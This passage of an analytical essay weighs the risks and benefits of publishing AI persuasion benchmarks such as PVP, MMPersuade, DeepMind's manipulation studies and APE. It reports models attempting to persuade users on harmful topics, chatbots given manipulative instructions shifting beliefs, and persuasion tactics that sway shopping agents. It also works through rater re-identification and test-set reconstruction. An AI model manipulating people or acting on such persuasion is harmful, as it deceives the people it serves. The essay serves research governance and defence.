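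For the pictures from Google, about half the dataset, the researchers release only links, to avoid licensing problems. The links will gradually break, which will hinder people checking the results more than people training a generator, because the DALL-E images and their ratings will remain. The researchers also don't announce a release of the trained evaluator, but this offers little protection. Anyone with the data, the code and a modest computing budget could train another 8-billion-parameter model on the same 63,423 ratings.

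The labels that MIDAS Research hosts have a stricter licence than PVP. It is a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use and requires anyone who shares an adapted version to use the same licence. An advertising agency that respects the licence can't use the labels to sell phones, but a political campaign might argue that its use isn't commercial, and a scammer would ignore the terms. The stricter licence also covers the less sensitive dataset, since the labels only name the strategy in an advertisement, while PVP records how strongly each picture motivated people.

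### MMPersuade's advice to its readers

Qiu and colleagues address misuse more directly, acknowledging that knowing what persuades models could be misused. They recommend using the results to develop safeguards, such as detectors and better instructions for models, rather than to persuade people more effectively. They also note that every image and video is synthetic, that the benchmark targets no individual or protected group, and that all their experiments used simulated conversations.

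The recommendation isn't a licence condition, so a reader who ignores it breaks no agreement. It may still influence researchers who care about their reputation, but they were already unlikely to run a scam.

Because the media are synthetic, the dataset contains no real person's face or private photographs used without permission, and there are no participants to identify. But a synthetic image can mislead people as well as a real one can. Some of MMPersuade's items imitate news segments or online discussions, and those in the misinformation scenarios argue for false claims. Someone could post such an item unchanged, without training a model. The likely harm depends on the claims. Farm, the source of these scenarios, took its questions from three public question-answering benchmarks, so most of the claims are probably less useful to a propagandist than, say, invented evidence about an election.

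It is also unclear how much of this material is public. Qiu and colleagues say that on publication they will release scripts for building the images and videos from text conversations, running the tests and calculating the scores, but their list doesn't include the images and videos themselves. Someone with the scripts and the prompts could make similar images about any topic, so these may be more useful to a manipulator than the original images.

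The paper's defence that it studies only the persuasion of models is also incomplete, because a seller gains by persuading an AI agent that shops for people. The paper reports which of Cialdini's principles work best on the tested models. In the commercial scenarios with images or video, the average agreement score was 4.48 out of 5 for reciprocity (offering something in return) and 3.50 for authority. A seller can use these figures without downloading anything. Developers can also use them to make their agents more resistant, and the title and abstract of the revised paper, *Seeing is Believing?*, are about agents persuading one another. But the figures help developers only if they act on them before sellers do.

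### What Google DeepMind gave away

King says Google DeepMind is releasing all the materials needed to run its human studies, in the hope that they will help protect people and advance the field. The paper's appendices include the wording of the policies, the arguments on the information cards, and the reviews of the invented food supplements. Other researchers could use these to run the same test on another company's model, which would be much harder with only a description of the method.

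Reviews of supplements that don't exist are of little use to a manipulator. The definitions and examples of the eight manipulative cues are more sensitive, because someone could paste them into a chatbot's instructions. Whether this would make the chatbot more effective depends on the topic. On public policy, as described earlier, manipulative instructions made no significant difference. In the finance study, however, Akbulut and colleagues found that a chatbot with such instructions strengthened the existing leanings of significantly more people, and in the health study it got significantly more people to switch sides. The list of cues may not explain these differences, because the comparison chatbot was told not to deceive anyone.

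The paper also reports which cues correlated with belief change in the policy conversations. People were more likely to change their beliefs when the model maligned other groups or made them doubt their surroundings, and less likely to when it appealed to fear or guilt. These correlations don't show that the cues caused the difference. The model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting, in which case avoiding guilt wouldn't help a manipulator.

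The experiments ran on Google's *Deliberate Lab*, an online platform for studies in which people and language models talk to each other. Researchers can log in to Google's version or run their own copy of the code, which Tsai, Qian and Behr (2025) released under the Apache 2.0 licence. Like the MIT licence, it allows commercial use, so a company could use the platform to find out which of ten sales chatbots gets people to commit the most money. The company would still have to pay participants, so the platform probably helps a university more than a retailer that can test chatbots on its own customers.

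King adds that the research covers only general manipulation, and that Google DeepMind tests dangerous topics such as terrorism and child safety separately. The released materials therefore don't include arguments on those topics. But this choice of topics doesn't restrict what others do with the method. Someone could replace the cards about farm subsidies with cards about joining an armed group and use the rest of the procedure unchanged.

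### Could someone identify PVP's raters?

Kim and colleagues replaced participants' names with ID numbers and call this anonymisation. But the sample records in their paper include each rater's exact age, gender, habit, the message they rated, and scores for personality, values and moral views. Together, these details could identify a rater even if none of them would alone.

The message field poses the greatest risk of identifying a rater, because only about four people rated each message. Suppose a 34-year-old woman tells a colleague that she was paid to rate pictures about drinking less. The colleague downloads the dataset and finds the four people who rated that message. If raters are spread evenly over 40 ages and two genders, the chance that none of the other three shares her age and gender is (79/80)³, or about 96%. In that case, the colleague can see whether she said she was already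 drinking less, her neuroticism score and her views on morality.

Publishing age groups instead of exact ages would help less than we might expect. With four age groups and two genders, the chance that she is the only match is (7/8)³, or 67%.

Personality scores could also identify people. The questionnaire measures five traits, and if each score runs from 2 to 10, there are 9⁵, or 59,049, possible combinations. That is over 23 for each of PVP's 2,521 raters, so many raters probably have a combination that no one else in the dataset has. To identify a rater this way, someone would need that person's scores from another source, such as an employer's personality test, and people's answers vary from one test to the next. This attack is therefore less likely to succeed than the colleague's, which requires only a remark heard over lunch. Neither is likely to happen to any particular rater, but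 once the data is public, raters can't withdraw theirs from every copy.

Other researchers with similar data have been more cautious. For *A Cross-Platform and Cross-Interaction Study of User Personality*, Samani, Guntuku and colleagues (2018) collected images that people had posted or liked online, and had personality scores for some of those people. The files are under permanent embargo, and applicants have to contact the researchers and sign an agreement to use them only for research. UC Santa Cruz requires people to fill out a form on its website to download *The Persuasion and Personality Corpus*, which combines people's personality traits with their responses to arguments. But the same page also lists a GitHub repository, and if it has the same data, the form doesn't control who gets them.

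### Consent, deception and the Zurich experiment

Participants in Google DeepMind's studies knew they were taking part in research, but not what it was about. Akbulut and colleagues told participants in the finance and health studies that they would be testing a new AI platform. They told participants in the policy study that local non-profit organisations were partners in the research and could receive part of the participants' bonus. These organisations didn't exist, and the researchers forbade participants to leave the browser window so that nobody could look the organisations up.

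Deception of this kind is common in psychology, and it is hard to avoid here because someone who knows that a chatbot is trying to manipulate them will behave differently. At the end, every participant watched a video, read an explanation and had to take a quiz to show they had understood it. An internal ethics committee chaired by independent academics supervised the work.

A debriefing can correct a false belief about an invented supplement, since nobody can go on to buy it. It may be less effective for opinions about real policies, because a participant who learns that the model had a hidden goal may still find its arguments convincing. The problem would be more serious for deeply held personal beliefs. King says that Google DeepMind is exploring how to test manipulation of such beliefs ethically.

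Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Over several months, they posted more than a thousand AI-written comments from accounts they controlled. They did not tell users that they were arguing with an AI, and gave them no chance to refuse. Some comments claimed a false identity, such as that of a trauma counsellor. For some replies, the researchers also had a model guess the person's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts.

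The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and asked the university to prevent publication. The university at first considered blocking publication disproportionate, but after a public outcry the researchers decided not to publish their results. An ethics committee had reviewed the project beforehand and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding.

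The main scientific argument for the secrecy was that people on a forum may argue differently from people who are paid to chat. This realism is an advantage over the experiments described earlier. But the users had come for an honest discussion, and some were arguing about painful personal subjects. The decision not to publish couldn't undo this, but it denied the researchers a reward and avoided drawing more attention to users whose posts anyone can find with a search engine. It probably did little to prevent misuse, because a draft with the main findings was already circulating and the method takes no special skill to copy.

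### What reviewers check

An ethics review board mainly checks how a study will treat its participants: whether they consent, what risks they face, whether the benefits justify those risks, and how the researchers will protect their privacy. Kim and colleagues had their board's approval, which is good evidence that rating pictures about seatbelts did not harm the participants, but much weaker evidence about what others might do with the ratings. Under US regulations on research with human participants, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained among the risks they consider.

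Large AI conferences fill part of this gap with checklists. NeurIPS asks authors whether they discuss harmful uses of their work and what safeguards they have for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. The ACL conferences on language processing ask about potential risks, licences and intended uses. These questions encourage researchers to think about misuse, but authors assess their own work, usually after they have built the dataset. A reviewer could notice that a promise like PVP's conflicts with the licence, but can't easily check what happens to the data after the conference.

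Protecting participants and preventing misuse can also require different changes to the same dataset. Removing the viewer profiles from PVP would eliminate most of the privacy risk, but it would do little to hinder someone who wanted to build a more persuasive image generator, because the profiles barely improved the evaluator's predictions.

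## When should a persuasion benchmark be published, and in what form?

Whether to publish a persuasion benchmark depends on which parts the researchers would release and to whom, because each argument for or against release holds for only some parts of the benchmark. Supporters of open release say that it lets outsiders check results, lets the public compare developers, and helps researchers build defences. Supporters of restriction say that nobody can take back published data, that people can use it to train persuasive models, and that the public's defences improve slowly.

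### What it takes to check a result

Outsiders can find some problems only if they have the raw data. Kim and colleagues published every PVP rating, so Lee and colleagues could discover that some raters' scores averaged near 0 and others' near 10. They could not have seen this in a table of average scores per image.

Other checks need much less. Google said in its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro that the model attempted manipulation more often than earlier models, but that it saw no evidence that the model was more effective. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, noticed that in Google's figures the odds of one kind of belief change had more than doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro, with error bars covering almost the whole chart. They conclude that the newer model is most likely more persuasive. That is the best single guess, but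 with so few data points the increase could also be due to chance. They needed only the estimates and error bars to see that Google's result was inconclusive.

An independent auditor could also check confidential data without exposing it to anyone else. This is a good objection to publishing when people already know which errors to look for. But Lee and colleagues came across the differences between PVP's raters while building their own judge, and an auditor with a checklist might have missed them.

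### Comparing developers

A public ranking might push developers to fix their models. The best evidence on this comes from the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), a text-only test released in 2025 by a team led by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. APE measures a model's propensity to attempt persuasion. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) defines an attempt as any content with the apparent goal of shaping, reinforcing or changing a person's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions, whether or not it works. The team measures attempts partly because it would be unethical to test whether a model can talk participants into terrorism.

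APE has 600 topics, 100 in each of six categories that range from harmless opinions, such as "cake is better than pie", to conspiracy theories and serious crimes. The tested model is told to persuade a simulated user, whose initial belief in the statement is between 0 and 20 out of 100. Another model then decides whether each message is an attempt to persuade.

In August 2025, *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues) reported that even the cautious Claude 4 Opus attempted persuasion in about 30% of cases on the most harmful topics. The researchers had told Google about Gemini's results, and the latest version of Gemini 2.5 already attempted to persuade people on extreme topics at a rate more than 50 percentage points lower than earlier versions.

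When Kowal and colleagues tested newer models in February 2026, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 made almost no attempts to persuade on the most harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro made them about 90% of the time, compared with 35% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its rate fell to about 25% when it was set to reason at greater length.

These results can't show that publication caused the improvements. OpenAI and Anthropic may have strengthened their models' refusals for other reasons, and there is no comparison group of developers who never heard of APE. Google received a private report as well as the published one, and its next flagship model did worse. The earlier improvement in Gemini 2.5 may have come from the private report alone.

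The re-test shows the value of running the same test on successive models, though FAR.AI could have done that with a private benchmark. Publishing the benchmark lets developers run the test before launch and lets others check FAR.AI's figures. But publication also lets a developer train a model to refuse the 600 published topics without making it much safer on others. FAR.AI released its topic-generation code, so testers can generate new topics.

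A terrorist recruiter could also use a ranking to find a model that will help, but could learn the same thing by asking each model for a few minutes. Publishing which of a thousand images works best on people would save the recruiter far more work.

### Can anyone patch an audience?

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains when publishing risky research helps defenders more than attackers. Publication helps attackers if they can use the research and wouldn't have obtained the knowledge otherwise. It helps defenders if they learn something new from it and someone can turn that knowledge into an effective fix that spreads at a reasonable cost.

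Software flaws often meet the conditions for defenders because a programmer can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. But when a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, the only simple and complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing locks all over the world.

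Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse is often closer to the case of the locks, because it exploits useful social habits. In one case, criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone. People can't simply stop trusting voices, since a familiar voice is usually good evidence of who is calling. Similarly, an audience that ignored every upsetting photograph would be harder to manipulate but would also ignore pictures of real floods.

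A developer can fix a weakness that a persuasion benchmark exposes in a model by retraining the model and replacing it for every user at once. APE exposes such weaknesses, as does MMPersuade, which tests models as the targets of persuasion. PVP instead records how people respond to images, and no comparable fix exists for a whole population. Even for models, the fix is imperfect. Google's improvement to Gemini 2.5 didn't carry over to Gemini 3 Pro, and after FAR.AI retrained GPT-4o on harmful examples, the model almost never refused.

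The closest equivalent for people is probably information that comes with the persuasive message. Some laws and bills require labels on AI-generated content. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested such labels on 1,601 Americans in 2024. Each person read a message by GPT-4o about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it.

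The messages moved support by 9.7 points out of 100 on average. The AI label changed this by 0.1 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0), so it probably didn't remove more than about a fifth of the effect. Almost 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain the result. The word "expert" might explain it, because it could have made the AI sound more reliable. The study used only text, on policies that few people had firm views about.

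Warning people that a chatbot may be trying to persuade them worked better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans in which chatbots argued about politics, usually against the participant's initial view. Before the conversation, some participants read that a chatbot can be instructed to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. This warning reduced the change in people's views by 48% (37% to 59%). Adding which side the chatbot would take made no detectable difference.

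Measured in points, the reduction averaged about 2 on a 100-point scale, compared with a shift of about 8 among people who saw no warning. This makes the reduction a quarter rather than a half, because the two averages weight the topics differently. The paper hasn't been peer reviewed, and some participants may have reported less change because they didn't want to seem gullible after reading the warning.

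It is also unclear whether the warning made people more discerning or just harder to persuade. Trust in AI fell by only 0.8 points, which could be chance. But Orchinik and Rand didn't compare honest arguments with misleading ones, and a warning that halved the effect of good health advice would do harm. Companies can also show the warning in the chatbots they run, but a scammer running his own chatbot won't.

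Neither experiment needed a dataset of persuasive messages and ratings. Gallegos and colleagues took their four policies from a dataset that Anthropic had published, but they generated new messages and collected new responses. So researchers can test some defences without access to the most sensitive data. But building a detector of manipulative images would require many labelled examples.

Detectors can also help attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe describe Grover, a model that researchers built to write fake news so that they could learn to detect it. When the team removed the articles its detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect unless the detector was trained on many of them. Anyone with a copy of a detector can filter their own output this way.

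### What nobody can take back

Researchers can publish withheld data later, but they can't recall files that people have already downloaded. This is a good reason to release less at first if they aren't sure how dangerous the data is. OpenAI did this in 2019 with its language model GPT-2, releasing a small version first and larger ones in stages.

Delaying publication also has drawbacks, because results on particular models go out of date quickly, and so do defences built for those models. Withholding a benchmark may also achieve little if others can do the same work. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their version, partly to show that a malicious group could also replicate it.

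Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They reject the argument that a team may publish because someone else soon will, since everything would get published if every team reasoned that way. Their rule is a good one for a conference or a funder, but it is harder to apply to a single team that knows a rival will release nearly the same dataset next month, because withholding its own may protect nobody.

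Image ratings would probably help only a little in training persuaders, as the estimates for PVP suggest, and some actors would gain more than others. Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to help most in a "Goldilocks zone" of actors who are skilled enough to use the research but not to produce it themselves. A large retailer already has its own data, and a scammer who can't train a model has little use for the ratings. The ratings would most help a small consultancy with a good engineer and no money for a survey.

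Who a benchmark helps also depends on what the researchers release. Ratings help people who can train a model, while a trained evaluator also helps people who can only run one. An evaluator with a simple web page, where users upload two posters and see which should work better, would help almost anyone. Researchers who publish their ratings therefore don't also have to publish a trained evaluator.

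### A dispute about persuasion predictors

Lennart Finke, a statistics student, discussed publishing such predictors with readers of LessWrong, a forum with many posts about AI safety. Anthropic had found that models' scores for how persuasive arguments were didn't correlate well with human judgements. In *Can we predict persuasiveness better than Anthropic*, Finke used Anthropic's published data to ask how well people's responses predict one another.

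Participants had rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading an argument. Finke found 795 pairs of people who had read the same argument and started from the same rating. In 52% of pairs, both people's ratings changed by the same amount. Three language models predicted the change correctly 51%, 43% and 53% of the time. By this measure the models did about as well as another person, which is a low standard because always guessing "no change" would have been right 65% of the time.

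Finke worried about predicting persuasiveness because he thought choosing only the most persuasive generated text would be a crucial part of automated persuasion. He still suggested turning existing persuasion studies into published tests that could give early warning of dangerous capabilities.

A commenter replied that any contribution to measuring persuasion contributes directly to a dangerous capability, and asked what the tests would add, since people would presumably notice models becoming more persuasive anyway. Finke answered that people would see the improvement without knowing why or how it happened. He added that a predictor could protect people, for instance by flagging a persuasive email and offering to rephrase it. But he agreed that researchers should consider sharing improvements on his baseline only with safety organisations. The code for the baseline, Finke's *persuasion-prediction*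 (2024), is public under an MIT licence.

The commenter is right that better prediction helps persuaders, but people might not notice a gradual increase in persuasiveness. Someone who changes their mind after talking to a model can't tell how much a weaker model would have changed their view. Early warning therefore requires measurement, but the predictor doesn't have to be public. Researchers can run a private test on each new model and publish the scores.

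The email filter is a better argument for releasing a predictor, though a company could offer the filter without letting anyone download the predictor. Scammers could still send themselves test emails to see which ones the filter flags. If the predictor were accurate, they would have to make their emails less persuasive to get past it. With a predictor as weak as those in Finke's test, they could easily find persuasive emails that get low scores.

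### Who acts on the scores?

Publishing scores does more good if someone has to respond to them. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety rules (Flynn, King and Dragan, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025). Under the April 2026 version of those rules, a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, in a way that could reasonably result in severe harm (Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026).

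If a model reaches the threshold, the company has to develop safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body must accept the argument before the company releases the model to the public. The company marks the threshold as exploratory and gives no number for it, so even with an excellent benchmark, an outsider couldn't show that a model had crossed it. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research institute GovAI makes the related criticism that the framework allows for outside experts but doesn't say when they would take part or what information they would get.

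Google DeepMind recommends only moderately strict security for models that reach the threshold, partly because it thinks social defences against large-scale misuse are viable. The experiments on labels and warnings don't justify that much optimism, and none of them tested images.

Akbulut and colleagues explain that Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. They say that the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes.

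A benchmark can't directly show that a model causes such harm, because researchers can't ethically inflict significant harm on participants. Akbulut and colleagues use small stakes for this reason and treat the results as a sign of larger risks. A regulator could use a benchmark score as evidence that harm is likely, but would need other evidence to connect a rating of a poster to significant harm.

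### Releasing 10,000 political images

Suppose a university team has generated 10,000 images about taxes, immigration and climate policy. It asked 2,000 voters to each rate 100 randomly chosen images on a scale from 0 to 10, so each image has about 20 ratings. The team also recorded every voter's age, gender, party and personality scores. At PVP's rate of about five cents per rating, the 200,000 ratings cost about $11,000. The team could release the benchmark in seven ways.

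| Form of release | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | Images, ratings and profiles | Outsiders can't look for errors in the data |
| Protocol without stimuli | Images, ratings and profiles | Others can repeat the method but not the same test |
| Stimuli without ratings | Profiles, and which images worked | Anyone can post the images, and nobody can check the scores |
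| Ratings without viewer profiles | Some of the voters' privacy | Anyone can train a predictor, but not study which groups respond to what |
| Hidden test set | The fairness of the test | The team has to run the test for others |
| Gated access | Data from anonymous users | Some good researchers can't get in, and copies can leak |
| Full release | Nothing | The team loses control of the data, and voters lose privacy |

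Publishing only each model's average score and margin of error is safest. If a team also reported that threatening images worked best on older men, a campaign could copy that strategy without seeing any data.

The protocol would include the questions, the method for recruiting voters and the analysis code. Researchers in India could use it with images they generate themselves to test whether the results hold there. A political party could use it too, but it would have to pay for its own ratings, and market research already offers similar methods.

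The risk of releasing the images depends on what they show. A drawing of a tax form is harmless, while a realistic fake photograph of a candidate taking a bribe could mislead people as soon as someone posts it. The team could publish a sample and leave out images of fabricated events involving real people.

Deleting the profiles does not fully protect voters if each voter's ratings still share an ID number. Suppose a voter tells a friend about three images she rated. Each voter saw 1% of the images, so the chance that a given other voter saw the same three is about one in a million, and the chance that any of the other 1,999 did is about 0.2%. The friend can almost certainly find her ratings, and 100 ratings of political images would reveal a lot about her views.

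To prevent this, the team could subtract each voter's average from their ratings, round the results, and delete the ID numbers. Other researchers could still account for generous and harsh voters, but they couldn't study individual tastes or find careless voters. Someone training a general predictor would lose very little.

Deleting the profiles could hinder political targeting more than it would hinder someone using PVP, where profiles hardly improved predictions. A voter's party probably predicts their response to an image about immigration much better than their personality predicts their response to one about seatbelts. Full release would let researchers study these differences, but it would also let campaigns exploit them.

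To create a hidden test set, the team could publish 8,000 images with their ratings and keep the ratings of the other 2,000 secret. Developers of automated judges would submit predictions for those 2,000, and the team would return a score. This would stop developers from training on the secret ratings, although anyone could still train a persuader on the published 8,000. Hiding all the ratings would prevent that too, but then outsiders couldn't check them for errors.

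The team would also have to limit submissions. With 2,000 images, a judge's measured correlation has a standard error of about 0.02. A developer who submitted 16 equally good judges could expect the best to score about 0.04 too high by luck. Someone with unlimited submissions could also reconstruct many of the hidden ratings by changing one prediction at a time.

Gated access fails if even one recipient leaks the data. If 50 research groups have a copy and each has a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The gate would still delay misuse and discourage people who don't want to give their names. Grover's developers used a light version for several months, requiring researchers to email them for the larger models. A strict gate would exclude some capable independent researchers and might still admit a campaign consultant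 with a university post.

The team could release different parts of the benchmark in different forms. It could publish the protocol, the average scores and a few hundred harmless images, and run a hidden test for automated judges. Researchers who identify themselves could apply for the ratings, with ID numbers removed. The profiles could stay at the university, where staff would run other researchers' analyses and return only results for large groups. This would take staff time, and the university would need to keep paying for it after the original grant ended.

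For 10,000 images about seatbelts and exercise, most of these restrictions would be excessive, and the team could publish everything except the profiles. The case for restricting the data would be much stronger if the team had instead measured how much each political image changed people's attitudes, because a campaign would otherwise need 22,500 people to test even 100 images at 225 people each.
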